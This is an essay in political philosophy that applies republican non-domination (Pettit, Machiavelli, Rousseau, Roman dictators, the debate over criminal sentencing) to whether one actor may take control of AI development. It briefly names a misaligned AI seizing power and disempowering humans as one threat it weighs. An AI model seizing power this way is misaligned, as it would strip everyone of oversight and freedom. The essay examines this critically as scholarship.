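# Non-domination as a goal to maximize and the republican case for decisive action on AI

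## Freedom, domination and the question about AI

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is the view that people are free only when nobody holds unchecked power over them. It is unrelated to the American Republican Party. The idea goes back to Rome, where the law distinguished free citizens from slaves, who lived at the will of a master. Writers from Machiavelli to the American founders took it up, and since the 1980s the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have led a revival. Republicans call subjection to unchecked power domination, from the Latin *dominus*, a master. They define political freedom as non-domination, the secure absence of domination.

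A republican has reason to worry about advanced artificial intelligence, which may give some company, government or machine power over everyone else that no court or electorate can check. Suppose that one well-meaning actor could prevent this by taking control of AI development and deciding who may build advanced systems. That actor would hold unchecked power of its own, but there might still be less domination overall than if it had not acted. Whether the actor may do this depends on what domination is, and on whether non-domination is a good to increase or a limit on how people may treat each other.

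### The kindly slaveholder and the neglected colony

The main rival to the republican idea is freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin made famous as negative liberty. On this view, people are free to the extent that others leave their choices alone. Republicans think this view gives the wrong answer in two old examples, both found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*.

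In one, a slaveholder has the legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, even to whip them for fun, but he is good-natured and mostly lets them be. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have plenty of it, and certainly more than a brutal master's slaves. Stranger still, on this view a slave who studies his master's moods and learns to stay on his good side becomes freer, though his legal position stays the same. Republicans grant that such a slave is better off but deny that he is any freer. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

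The other example is a colony whose people have no political rights, but whose imperial ruler barely governs them. They revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the old one. Anyone who measures freedom only by counting interferences must conclude that independence has reduced the colonists' freedom. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies, thought they had been in servitude all along, because the power by which the people of England could make them pay one penny was also a power to take "the last penny they have".

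In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) draws the contrast by extending an image of Berlin's. Berlin pictured a free choice as a row of open doors, including doors the chooser doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at their own discretion, because anyone who walks through while a doorkeeper is there does so by permission.

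A sceptic will reply that the doorkeeper matters only because he might actually shut the door. William Paley made roughly this objection in 1785. In Jeremy Waldron's modern version, what counts is the prospect of interference, and talk of capacities is just a way of estimating how likely it is. Pettit answers that reformers can improve the odds either by making the master a better person or by making him less of a master, and that only the second makes anyone freer. This shows that the two ideals recommend different reforms, but it doesn't settle which of them deserves the name of freedom, and a reader who isn't persuaded by the slaveholder example will probably remain unpersuaded. The point still matters a great deal for AI. If only the odds of interference counted, an actor with a reliably kind character could take control of the technology with almost no loss of freedom for anyone, which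 republicans must deny.

### What domination is

Pettit gave his best-known definition of domination in a 1997 book, and Gädeke (2020) treats it as the seminal one in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*. On this definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has (1) a capacity to interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) with certain choices open to the other.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says an agent interferes with someone by removing one of their options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the example of a bicycle. Someone who wrecks your bicycle removes the option of riding it, someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and someone who convinces you that only idiots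 cycle misrepresents it. Only agents can dominate, so a snowstorm that keeps you off the road does not dominate you, though a company or government can. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues some goal as circumstances change, guided by its representation of its surroundings. This test is not very demanding, and although he is writing about people and their organisations, a capable AI system would seem to pass it.

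*The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit 2006) calls interference "arbitrary" when nothing forces the interfering party to track the interests of the person affected, as that person would be ready to state them. In later work Pettit prefers the word "uncontrolled". Arbitrary in this sense does not mean random or unjust. A slaveholder with fixed habits is predictable, but his power is still arbitrary. Pettit's example of non-arbitrary interference is Ulysses, whose sailors keep him bound to the mast on his own instructions. They interfere with him severely but do not dominate him. Whether power is arbitrary is therefore supposed to be a factual question about the controls on it, which people with different moral views could settle together. Republicans disagree about whether reliable public rules are enough to make power non-arbitrary, or whether the people subject to it must control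 it themselves.

The "certain choices" are mainly what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, associating with others, moving house or changing jobs. A free person has enough protection in these choices to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Domination also comes in degrees, and it lessens as interference becomes harder for the powerful party or has worse consequences for them. Without a scale of this kind, nobody could speak of reducing domination overall.

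### Why the power counts and not its use

An employer who could fire people for speaking out about the government might still let everyone say what they like at election time. According to Pettit, the employees then have latitude without liberty, because they can speak only as long as the employer is willing. Gädeke describes the same dependence from the side of the person with the power: even if I never stop you from doing anything, each of your options has changed from "do this" to "do this if it suits me". This condition remains even if the person with the power has, out of goodwill, never enforced it.

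Pettit distinguishes domination from the risk of it. An agent dominates others if it could interfere with them now should it want to, even if it never does. The mere possibility that an agent will gain such power is only a risk of domination, and people should worry about it in proportion to its probability. Without this distinction, domination might seem to be everywhere, since almost anyone could someday acquire the means to push other people around.

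The distinction makes the AI question harder. An AI taking over the world is so far only a risk, but an actor that took control of AI development to prevent this would dominate people from the day it succeeded. The case for taking control therefore needs some way to compare a certain domination with others that are only more or less likely.

Pettit thinks that a mugger with a gun dominates his victim. Gädeke would narrow the idea further, counting the mugger's power as domination only if lasting norms or institutions back it, as the law backed the slaveholder's. On that view, a single raid on an AI laboratory might be very wrong without being domination, while a standing, generally accepted power to decide who may run a laboratory would be a much clearer case.

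### Law, private power and the state

Law interferes with people by taxing, fining and imprisoning them, but republicans reject Jeremy Bentham's conclusion that every coercive law takes away some liberty. If the people who live under a law control how the state makes and applies it, the law is not the will of a master, and it may well free them from other masters. For example, a law that protects workers from being dismissed on a whim makes them freer, even though it interferes with their employers.

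Pettit explains how a whole people could exercise such control by describing what the state must be unable to do. It must be unable to fence its citizens in or single some of them out for worse treatment, and he relies on constitutional limits, independent courts and the rule of law to prevent this. It must also not be free to impose whatever laws it likes, even if it imposes them on everyone alike. Elections guard against this, as does the ability of any person or group to challenge the government in the courts, the media or the streets. Some people will still lose, as when the government decides to build a prison in your backyard against your wishes. Pettit's test is whether you have good reason to put the decision down to tough luck, and not necessarily to a hostile will in the government. He offers this as a sketch of how popular control could work, and he concedes elsewhere that no real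 state will manage it perfectly.

Domination can therefore come from private parties, such as slaveholders, husbands under the old marriage laws, or employers, or from the state. The Roman tradition called the first *dominium* and the second *imperium*. A state strong enough to protect people from each other is also strong enough to dominate them, but Pettit thinks the risk is worth running. If people each built up their own means of defence and retaliation, they would waste a lot of effort in an arms race, and one agency can usually protect everyone with less effort. His condition is that the agency must not itself dominate. An actor that took sole control of AI would be offering protection while dominating the people it protected.

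### Two readings of the ideal

On the goal reading, non-domination is something to promote. The right institutions are those that leave the least domination overall, and a smaller domination may be justified if it prevents a larger one. Pettit accepts this reading when he writes that republican theory requires the "promotion or maximization" of non-domination. He also accepts the trade-offs this involves. For example, a state may have reason to leave a workplace unregulated, although some people there dominate others, if the arrangement brings prosperity and more non-domination overall. Pettit and the criminologist John Braithwaite had already argued in 1990 for treating republican freedom as a goal, and Frank Lovett has since formulated the goal as minimizing expected domination. If one well-meaning actor's control of AI is the smaller domination, the goal reading appears to favour it.

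On the constraint reading, non-domination limits what anyone may do to others, even when breaking those limits would reduce domination overall. Each person has a claim not to live under another's unchecked power, and sparing somebody else something worse does not justify overriding it. The philosopher Rainer Forst bases a view of this kind on a right to justification, which means that people must be able, as equals, to demand and give reasons for the power others have over them. An actor that took control of AI without giving people that standing would immediately wrong them, however good its motives and however well things turned out. This reading faces a difficulty if the actor respects everyone's claim and stands aside, and everyone ends up under a worse master.

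### Four possible dominators

AI already raises republican worries on a smaller scale. *Digital Domination* (2025) finds unaccountable power in the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media, which can shape the thoughts and actions of people who have little power over them. The question about taking control of AI development concerns four dominators whose power could be far greater.

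The gatekeeper is a single actor that can decide who in the world may develop advanced AI. It could be a company, a government or an international body, and the argument assumes that it means well.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and the public did not intend. In the worst case, which Bales examines in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, AI systems seize power and humans lose theirs.

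The race winner is the company, state or group whose lead in AI gives it power that no rival can check. It need not have intended to rule anyone, since a lead built for profit or national defence could give it the same power.

An authoritarian state already has power over its people that they cannot check. Advanced AI could strengthen that power, for example by doing surveillance that now takes many willing officials, and could help the state extend its power abroad.

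## Sole power in emergencies: Roman dictators and Machiavelli's founders

Republicans object to masters, but some have defended putting one person in charge. The Roman Republic, which had thrown out its kings, often gave a single official, called a dictator, nearly the power of a king. Niccolò Machiavelli, in the *Discourses on Livy* (1531), and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in the *Social Contract* (1762), both defended this practice. Machiavelli also defended founders such as Romulus, who took sole power without anyone giving it to them. An actor that wanted to take control of AI in the name of freedom could appeal to either defence, but each has very different conditions.

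### How the Romans appointed a dictator

Two consuls, elected for a year, normally headed the Roman Republic. When a problem arose that they couldn't handle, the Senate would usually advise one of them to name a dictator, which he did alone and at night. Machiavelli admired this arrangement because he thought the consuls would be less resentful of taking another man's orders if they had made the choice themselves.

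A consul named the dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war, putting down a riot, holding an election when the consuls were too busy, or conducting a ceremony to ward off plague by driving a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple. The dictator was supposed to keep to his task. Lucius Manlius, named in 363 BC for the nail ceremony, started raising troops for a war instead. He had to resign before he could lead them anywhere, and he faced prosecution the following year.

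Within the task, the dictator's power was enormous. According to the Byzantine historian Zonaras (*Zonaras 7.13 Part IV*, translated by Sententiae Antiquae, 2016), a dictator could judge and execute citizens, including senators, both at home and on campaign, and nobody could prosecute him or appeal against him. But he could not take public money without a vote, or ride a horse unless he was about to lead out the army. Zonaras also gives the best-known limit, a six-month term, and explains that a man who held such power for longer might start wanting to be king.

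Under a dictator, the consuls stayed in office but followed his orders, the Senate kept some oversight, and the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens against officials, seem to have kept at least some of their power to object. Because of such evidence, and cases like that of Manlius, some modern historians doubt that dictators were ever as immune as Zonaras thought. According to Machiavelli, a dictator also could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's old institutions with new ones.

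The model dictator was Cincinnatus, whose story Livy tells in *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome. In 458 BC the neighbouring Aequi trapped a consul and his army in their camp. The other consul was not up to the job, so the Romans agreed to make Cincinnatus dictator. The Senate's envoys found him at work on his four-acre field. He rescued the army and, Livy reports, resigned on the sixteenth day, although he could have stayed for six months. When a consul named him dictator again in his old age, he at first refused, and then prayed that his years would not harm the republic.

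Livy wrote more than four centuries after these events, and few modern scholars put much faith in the traditional accounts of the earliest dictators. The story is better evidence of what Romans thought a dictator should be like than of what happened in 458 BC.

### Sulla and Caesar

The Romans named no dictators for some 120 years after about 200 BC, until Sulla revived the office in 82 BC after winning a civil war. The Greek historian Appian says in *Civil Wars* that Sulla wrote to the Romans suggesting he could be useful to them as dictator. They had no real choice, and welcomed the "pretence of an election" as something that at least looked like freedom. They appointed him, with no time limit, to make whatever laws he thought best and put the state in order. Appian writes that earlier dictators had also held autocratic power, but only for short periods, and that without a limit it became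 "an absolute tyranny".

Sulla had given up the dictatorship by 79 BC, but Julius Caesar still held it when he was assassinated in 44. Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49, to hold elections, and again in 48 and 47. He received the office for ten years in 46 and in perpetuity early in 44, shortly before his death. Mark Antony then abolished it.

Machiavelli rejected the argument that the title of dictator had enslaved Rome. He thought citizens had held military commands for so long that they could take what they liked, and without that title they would have found another, since "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". The sequence of events mostly supports him. ACOUP's *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022), an essay on a history blog, argues that the Republic had been essentially dead for several years before Caesar became perpetual dictator. Abolishing the office later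 did not prevent one-man rule. When a delegation begged Augustus to become dictator in 22 BC, he declined because he already had other ways of ruling. Still, Sulla and Caesar evidently thought the old title was worth having, and an office with a respectable history can make a seizure of power look more lawful than it is.

### The argument for a lawful emergency power

Machiavelli makes his positive case for the dictatorship in a chapter titled *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*. He argues that republics are slow because no council or official can do much without the agreement of others, and reaching agreement takes time. If a danger requires faster action and the law doesn't allow it, a republic must either obey its laws and be ruined or break them to survive. Breaking them may work, but it sets a bad example, because once people are used to seeing laws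 broken for good reasons, someone will break them for bad reasons while claiming good ones. Machiavelli concludes that a republic should write its emergency powers into law beforehand.

Machiavelli's modern example was Venice, where a few citizens could decide urgent matters without consulting anyone else. He almost certainly meant the Council of Ten, which the Venetians set up in 1310 to deal with a revolt and made regular in 1355. The example is awkward for him because a temporary body became permanent. Rousseau called the same council "a tribunal of blood", though he agreed with Machiavelli about Roman dictators.

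Machiavelli thought that free elections alone did not protect a people from tyranny. He discusses the Decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans freely elected to write laws and who became tyrants. Rome had suspended the consuls and tribunes while the ten were in office, so nobody could restrain them. He thought the early dictators were safe because their terms were short, their authority was limited and the Roman people were not yet corrupt. If he is right about corruption, the same office could be much more dangerous in a more corrupt society.

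Rousseau's conditions are stricter. He would suspend the laws only when the country's existence is at stake, which he thinks happens in "rare and obvious cases". If a more active government would be enough, the people should concentrate power in one or two of its existing members and leave the laws in force. They should name a supreme ruler only when the laws stand in the way. That ruler may silence the laws for a while and "can do anything, except make laws." The term must be very short, and nobody may extend it. In a crisis, Rousseau says, the state is soon either lost or saved, and after that a dictatorship is either tyrannical or useless.

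He justifies all this by the people's will. He argues that whatever else they want, they must want the state to survive, so nobody needs to ask them. This is the weakest part of his argument, because the people may well want the state to survive and still disagree about whether it is in danger or who should save it. A usurper could also make the same claim on their behalf.

Rousseau also blames Cicero for saving the state in the wrong way. As consul in 63 BC, Cicero put down a conspiracy led by Catiline, but he exceeded his legal powers to do it. Rousseau thinks a dictator could have dealt with Catiline lawfully. He suspects that Cicero wanted the glory for himself and couldn't be sure his colleague would name him dictator. Rousseau thinks the Romans were right both to honour Cicero as their liberator and to punish him as a law-breaker.

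### Did the limits hold?

The limits on the office seem to have held surprisingly well for most of its history. The historian Mark Wilson's long study *Dictator* (2021), as summarised in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* in 2022, counts 66 cases, and in only one did a dictator break his mandate by trying to stay in office too long. Others took on extra tasks, including lawmaking, but generally because someone had asked them to. Rousseau's rule that a dictator could never legislate therefore doesn't fully match Roman practice.

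The six-month limit is in doubt too. Wilson thinks it may have applied to the first dictators and then fallen out of use, because they set the example of resigning as soon as the job was done. Some later dictators stayed longer than six months, but other historians still treat six months as the legal maximum. If Wilson is right, a dictator's term was limited by his task, and this limit worked only because everybody could see when the task was over.

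According to Díaz Fernández's (2023) review of the same book, Wilson attributes the office's success more to need and trust than to any statute. People trusted the consul to pick the man best suited to the problem, and trusted that man to step down afterwards, as custom required. Wilson adds that a dictator stood alone before the whole community and, until the first century BC, had no army loyal to him personally, though the *Bryn Mawr* reviewer thinks this is open to debate. Rousseau similarly thought that a dictator inside the city could never have endangered Roman liberty, and that the threat came from the armies outside it.

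A custom also has to be practiced to survive. By the time Sulla revived the dictatorship, no living Roman had seen one, so neither he nor Caesar was bound by a tradition that anyone remembered. Wilson argues that Sulla still kept fairly close to the old pattern, since he limited the violence once in office and resigned when he thought he had finished, and that it was Caesar who broke the trust placed in dictators. This account is kinder to Sulla than Appian's, and it depends partly on Sulla having carried out his notorious purges before he became dictator.

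Two findings count against Machiavelli's picture of the dictatorship as an office that saved Rome from disaster. First, much of the work was routine. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* reports Wilson's figure of twelve dictators between 300 and 220 BC, only one of whom is recorded as commanding an army. It also reports Timothy Cornell's argument that Cicero's rule, that dictators were for serious wars and civil disorder, rarely matched practice in the office's heyday. Second, Rome later managed without dictators. When Spartacus's slave revolt threatened the city, the Senate sent a series of ordinary commanders, and apparently nobody called for a dictator. Machiavelli's claim that republics without such an authority will always come to ruin in a grave emergency looks too strong, although he would also have counted the Senate's emergency decrees to the consuls as a substitute.

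An early dictator may also not have dominated anyone in the modern republican sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that discretion is not arbitrary power if the person who has it must answer to publicly known goals and may use only certain means, as with the authority that the US Congress delegates to the Federal Reserve. An early dictator came fairly close to this, because he had one known task and custom and his fellow officials held him to it. His power to execute citizens without appeal may count against this view. But to the extent that the controls worked, the Romans gave one man great power without making him their master, rather than accepting a small domination to prevent a large one. Their example therefore supports the goal reading less than it first appears to.

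### The founder who acts alone

Machiavelli also argues for sole power without these controls. In the chapter translated as *Founding a Republic*, he says that a republic is rarely or never well founded, or completely reformed, unless one person does it alone. He thinks a group cannot design a constitution because its members will disagree about what is best. Once they have a good one, though, the same disagreements make them slow to abandon it, so one person should found the state and many should maintain it.

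Machiavelli's main example is Romulus, who killed his brother Remus and then consented to the death of Titus Tatius, who shared his throne. Machiavelli excuses both deaths on the principle that even when a founder's act is blameworthy, "the result should excuse him". To show that Romulus was working for the common good, he points out that Romulus set up a senate at once and kept for himself only the command of the army and the right to summon the senate. When the Romans later expelled their kings, they had to change little beyond replacing the king with two annual consuls. Machiavelli adds that a founder must not leave his power to an heir, who might use it for evil.

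A good result can excuse a founder only after the fact, but the people he rules have to decide whether to resist him before then. Machiavelli's Spartan example shows how hard this is. King Agis wanted to restore Sparta's ancient laws, and the ephors, the city's chief magistrates, killed him as a would-be tyrant. His successor Cleomenes had the same aim, concluded that he would need sole authority, and had the ephors killed. Machiavelli sides with the two kings, as does Rousseau, who calls the ephors tyrants. But the ephors could not know what Agis intended, and a real tyrant would also have talked about the ancient laws. Cleomenes did restore them, and soon afterwards the Macedonians defeated him. Machiavelli still calls his project just, so here he seems to excuse the founder for his intentions rather than the result.

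Machiavelli's excuse for a founder who seizes power is compatible with his claim that the powers citizens take for themselves harm a republic, because the two apply to different situations. A dictator serves a working republic, which has laws for appointing him and institutions that remain when he leaves. A founder has no working republic, or has one so decayed that he must remake it, so nobody can appoint him and he has no old order to return to. He also decides for himself that his action is necessary. Machiavelli thinks this is sometimes unavoidable, but a person who wrongly believes he is in Romulus's position will do great harm while thinking it justified.

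### What a later actor would need

Sulla could point to a vote, a title and a stated task, so a formal resemblance to the early dictators is not enough. To claim their precedent, an actor seeking emergency power over AI would need at least the following:

1. **Appointment by someone else.** The appointing body would need recognised authority over the people affected. For an actor deciding who in the world may build advanced AI, that means nearly everyone, and no existing body clearly has that authority.
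2. **An emergency that others can see.** The Romans knew that the Aequi had trapped their army. The danger from a future AI is a forecast, and informed people disagree about it.
3. **A task that ends.** A siege is over when the army gets out. Knowledge of how to build dangerous AI would remain after any one project had been stopped, so the actor could always say that its work was unfinished.
4. **Institutions that keep working.** Courts, legislatures and other governments would have to keep powers that the actor could not remove, including control of something it needed, as the Senate controlled the money.
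5. **No means of staying on by force.** This may be the hardest condition to meet, because sole control of advanced AI could give the actor what their armies gave Sulla and Caesar.

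## Non-domination becomes a target, 1990 to 1997

Machiavelli excused Romulus for his brother's death because of the result, but had no general way to say which results were good enough. Modern republicans began to develop one in a debate about criminal punishment. In 1990 Pettit and John Braithwaite proposed that the whole criminal justice system should aim to maximize republican freedom, which they called dominion. By Pettit's account, he reworked the idea as "anti-power" in 1996 and renamed it non-domination in 1997 in *Republicanism*, where he made it the goal of the state as a whole.

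### Why criminal justice needed a target

At the time, many theorists of sentencing believed in "just deserts", the view that the severity of a punishment should depend chiefly on the seriousness of the crime. They doubted that prisons could reform offenders, and they hoped that tying punishment to seriousness would limit judges' discretion and reduce sentences overall.

Braithwaite had objected in 1982 that this view deals badly with white-collar crime, as de Graaff (1993) recounts in *The Poverty of Punishment*. The authorities catch very few white-collar criminals and often offer the worst of them immunity. If prison isn't achieving much, someone who cares about results can make the system fairer by sending fewer ordinary criminals there, but a desert theorist can't, because those criminals still deserve their sentences.

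Braithwaite and Pettit (1990), in *Not Just Deserts*, wanted a theory that covered the whole criminal justice system, including what to make a crime, and they thought that earlier writers had concentrated too much on sentencing. *Republican Criminology and Victim Advocacy*, a restatement of their theory, gives an example of how a sentencing rule can defeat itself if nobody has thought about the people who must apply it. In eighteenth-century England, the penalty for stealing more than 40 shillings was death. Juries, prosecutors and police who disagreed either let thieves off or found them guilty of stealing 39 shillings. Braithwaite and Pettit concluded that all parts of the system should serve one target, and that people should judge the system by how well it reaches that target. This makes the theory consequentialist, meaning that it assesses institutions by their results.

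They set three tests for the target:

1. It should be uncontroversial, so that people with different politics can accept it.
2. It should be stabilizing, which means that officials who pursue it have reason to respect people's rights reliably, and not just when this happens to be useful.
3. It should be satiable, so that officials can at some point have done enough and do not need ever more intrusive powers.

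Minimizing crime, the obvious target for criminal justice, does poorly on the last two tests. There is always more crime to prevent, and the police could prevent some of it by searching homes at random or framing people they suspect. Maximizing happiness has a similar problem, since it protects rights only when violating them would not make people happier overall.

Dominion works better as a target because it includes security. People have dominion when they are safe from interference and everyone knows it. If the police may break into any house for a good enough reason, householders lose some dominion even if the police never come. An official who wants to promote dominion therefore has a reason to respect people's rights. At some point, extra police powers will take away more dominion than they protect.

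The first test is more doubtful. Most people would agree that freedom matters, but may not agree that it should be the only target. *Criminal law and republican liberty*, a later paper on Pettit's account, denies that criminal law matters solely or mainly because it protects people from domination.

De Graaff lists four presumptions that guide the theory in practice: parsimony, the checking of power, reprobation and reintegration. Under these, courts should punish sparingly, explain their decisions, and express disapproval of the crime while trying to bring the offender back into the community. Sentences should have maximums but no minimums. Pettit presented *Criminalization, decriminalization and republican theory* at a congress in Budapest in 1993. There he added that the state should make something a crime only if doing so increases dominion, and he thought Western countries would then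 have to decriminalize a good deal.

### The many potential victims

Von Hirsch, a leading desert theorist, and Andrew Ashworth, a professor of criminal law, attacked the book in 1992. Pettit and Braithwaite replied that courts should try to repair the damage a crime does to dominion through what they called the three Rs. In recognition, the offender acknowledges that the victim is a free person with a claim to respect. Recompense makes up for the material harm. Reassurance restores the sense of security that the victim and the community had before the crime.

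Ashworth and von Hirsch (1993), in *Desert and the Three Rs*, thought that valuing reassurance could again justify harsh punishment. If dominion includes feeling safe, tougher penalties may be a good way to provide that feeling. Offenders would lose some dominion, but there are likely to be more potential victims than offenders, so anyone adding up dominion would favour the victims. They accepted that harsher sentences often have little measurable effect on crime, but the sentences might still make people feel safer, and this "placebo effect" would count in favour of imposing them.

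Pettit and Braithwaite had argued that harsh sentencing threatens everybody, because everyone is a potential convict as well as a potential victim. Ashworth and von Hirsch called this too easy. They accepted that ordinary citizens would have something to fear if courts convicted people on weaker evidence. But if the standard of proof stayed the same and only repeat offenders and people guilty of sexual or violent crimes got longer sentences, most citizens would not expect to receive one and would probably feel more secure.

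Ashworth and von Hirsch also compared two offenders. One commits a minor crime, but he is poor and defiant, has a vindictive victim and seems likely to offend again. The other commits a more serious crime, but he is quick to apologise, can afford compensation, has a forgiving victim and seems unlikely to reoffend. All three Rs suggest treating the minor offender more harshly. Ashworth and von Hirsch thought the upper limits that Braithwaite and Pettit had promised were too vague to prevent this.

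### No licence to optimize

Pettit and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Three Rs of Republican Sentencing*, denied that they had given courts a "licence-to-optimise", meaning permission to ignore who had done what and choose whatever sentence had the best overall results. In their view, the system as a whole should aim to maximize dominion, and it will do this better if judges have a narrower job.

Several of their answers are about the facts. Reassurance means returning people to the level of security they had before the crime, so judges have no reason to keep raising that level. Severe punishment takes a lot of dominion from offenders and adds little deterrence, as the critics had more or less admitted. The state should decriminalize conduct if every response to it would reduce dominion more than the conduct does. A judge may go easier on one of the two offenders because of the circumstances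 but may never exceed the upper limit for the other. They added that strict desert is also very unfair when the authorities are lucky to convict even ten per cent of offenders.

If these were the only answers, the theory would still permit savage sentences in a society where such sentences really did protect the majority. Pettit and Braithwaite therefore also argue from the definition of dominion. A person with dominion is never at another's mercy in any position that he occupies or "could realistically occupy". If there were no upper limit on sentences, a court could lock a convicted person up indefinitely or make him his victim's servant for life. Any citizen could come before such a court, perhaps by mistake, and would then be at the mercy of judges and prison officials, in a position little better than a slave's. Unlimited sentencing therefore reduces everyone's dominion, including that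 of people who will never be tried.

They say a court with unlimited powers deprives people of dominion even if most people think they are unlikely to be convicted. Republicans hold that a benign dictator does the same, however unlikely he is to interfere with them.

The parallel is inexact because a dictator already has everyone in his power, while a court with unlimited sentencing has full power only over the people it convicts. Pettit's later distinction between domination and the risk of it makes this difference awkward for the parallel. If an innocent citizen only risks coming under the court's power, the loss should depend on how likely that is, which is close to what Ashworth and von Hirsch said. A defender could reply that the judges are already in office, and that only a trial, which may go wrong, protects the citizen from them. This reply seems right if courts often make mistakes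 or governments put pressure on them, but very reliable courts threaten ordinary citizens much less than a dictator does.

The argument also works better against unlimited sentences than against harsh ones. A legislature could make life imprisonment the mandatory penalty for a third burglary and announce it to everyone. The penalty would be brutal, but nobody would be subject to a judge's whim. To object to it, Pettit and Braithwaite would have to return to the facts about deterrence and how much dominion the burglar loses. They have given a good reason to have upper limits but have not said where to set them, so the complaint about vagueness still stands.

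Some offenders also reject the institution that is supposed to protect everyone's freedom. De Graaff describes a man from the Wiradjuri, an Aboriginal people of New South Wales. He was awaiting trial and denied that Australian courts had any authority over him. The authorities had taken him from his mother when he was eight, and he considered himself at war with the society that had done this. De Graaff thought that a republican court would fail to reconcile him with anyone and end up imprisoning him. Pettit and Braithwaite conceded that Western courts may be the wrong place for such cases, and said that republicans could not support a demand for recompense if the resentment it caused would reduce dominion overall. But in practice, officials whose authority the man has never accepted would have to estimate that effect.

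### When the power is used once

The sentencing argument concerns a power that officials keep. Its implications are less clear for an outsider who uses unchecked power only once. Suppose a private group finds out that a general is about to stage a coup. The members break into his arsenal, destroy the weapons, and disband. No law authorises them, and nobody can stop them.

A judge's unlimited discretion would threaten every citizen for as long as the law stayed in force, but the group's power is gone by the next morning. The raid prevents a great deal of domination and seems to involve very little, and on Gädeke's narrower definition it may involve none. So the reply to Ashworth and von Hirsch doesn't rule out the raid.

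The reply regains much of its force if the group can do the same thing again. People who can destroy one arsenal can often destroy another, and their promise to disband depends on their goodwill, which republicans refuse to rely on. Until the group has given up the means to do it, everyone else is like people under a benign dictator.

If society accepted such raids, anyone with the means and a sincere belief in the danger could strike, and everybody would live at the mercy of whoever came to think them dangerous. As with unlimited sentencing, this would be true even if raids were rare. However, this is an argument against a general permission, and the group might answer that it is asking for no permission and setting no precedent. Braithwaite and Pettit were designing institutions, so their theory gives a legislator a reason not to grant judges unlimited power, but it offers less guidance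 to someone who already has such power and is deciding whether to use it.

If non-domination is a goal to maximize, a great deal depends on whether the power really ends. A gatekeeper's power might not end, unlike an early Roman dictator's.

### From the courts to the whole state

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that the state should treat non-domination as a goal rather than a constraint. The same choice arises with peace. Someone who treats peace as a constraint refuses to fight in any war, while someone who treats it as a goal will join a war if winning it will lead to fewer wars. In *Sommario per punti*, a summary for the book's Italian edition, Pettit (2000) calls treating non-domination as a goal the most natural way to present the ideal and says that the republican tradition has generally been consequentialist.

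The appeal to tradition is only partly convincing. Machiavelli's defence of Romulus fits it, but someone who treats non-domination as a constraint could also approve of the early Roman dictatorship, which was subject to controls.

Maximizing non-domination requires a way to measure domination, and Pettit's summary describes two dimensions. Domination is more intense when the possible interference is more severe, easier to carry out, or more arbitrary. It is more extensive when it affects a wider range of choices. Pettit would generally reduce intensity first. On this view, a state should make people secure against masters before it addresses how many options they have, and it may pass laws that remove some options if those laws are properly controlled. These dimensions allow rough comparisons of institutions but do not produce a number. Lovett later proposed a more exact formula based on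 expected domination.

Pettit also answers the complaint that maximizing sacrifices the few to the many. He argues that non-domination is an egalitarian good, meaning that a society tends to have the most of it when everyone enjoys it with equal intensity. He reasons that people's security depends on how their power compares with other people's, so giving more power to the strong makes the weak less secure. If this is right, a state that left a minority defenceless to please the majority would usually fail to maximize non-domination. But this argument relies on what usually happens, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks a minority's claims should never depend on such facts.

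In the summary, Pettit also says that non-domination consists in the protection people get from good institutions, such as laws, courts and public norms, and is not a separate effect that those institutions cause. He compares it to immunity, which consists in having the right antibodies in the blood. A single rescuer who destroys a would-be tyrant's weapons has therefore removed one threat but has not yet given people non-domination, since they may be just as exposed to the next tyrant. People also need institutions that the rescuer does not control.

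### Small dominations for the sake of less domination

Pettit's state may tolerate some private domination, as in the unregulated workplace, and may also commit minor acts of domination itself if they reduce the total. *Republican Freedom Against Pluralism* (Wu 2016) calls these acts incidental and gives Pettit's example of special prerogatives for Parliament. British parliamentary privilege shows how this could work. Nobody can sue a member of Parliament for what they say in debate, so a member could slander a private citizen, who would have no remedy in the courts. But members can also accuse ministers and rich companies without fear of being sued, and this may protect people from much more dangerous kinds of power.

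Pettit knew that a goal can lead to conclusions that seem plainly wrong. He guards against this with reflective equilibrium, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. We compare a principle with our considered judgements about particular cases and adjust one or the other until they fit. If maximizing non-domination seemed to require something appalling, we would have reason to revise the principle.

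Wu objects that this safeguard works only by bringing in other values, so that non-domination is no longer the single standard for the state. This goes a little too far, because Pettit can say that our judgements are evidence about whether he has found the right goal and need not be extra goals. But the method is less helpful in unfamiliar cases. People have centuries of experience with parliamentary privilege and fairly settled opinions about it, but no such experience of one organisation deciding who may build a world-changing technology, so their judgements about that will be much less reliable.

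Parliamentary privilege is also very different from sole control. In Pettit's design, the state that grants the privilege is under constitutional limits and popular control. Members of Parliament can lose their seats, and other institutions can respond to them. The example shows that Pettit will accept some domination within a system that limits it, but not that he would accept an actor outside the system who is accountable to nobody.

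Two remarks in his summary count against such an actor. One is that constitutional limits would be necessary even if people were as virtuous as angels, because the limits are meant to keep arbitrary will out of government, whether that will is good or bad. A gatekeeper's good intentions would therefore not exempt it from those limits.

The other remark is about zealous officials, who may decide that breaking the law would serve the state's goal. Pettit replies that non-domination, unlike other goals, doesn't give such officials sufficient reason to bend the law. Presumably this is because an official who breaks the law for the sake of freedom puts other people under his own unchecked will, and so creates some of the domination he is trying to remove.

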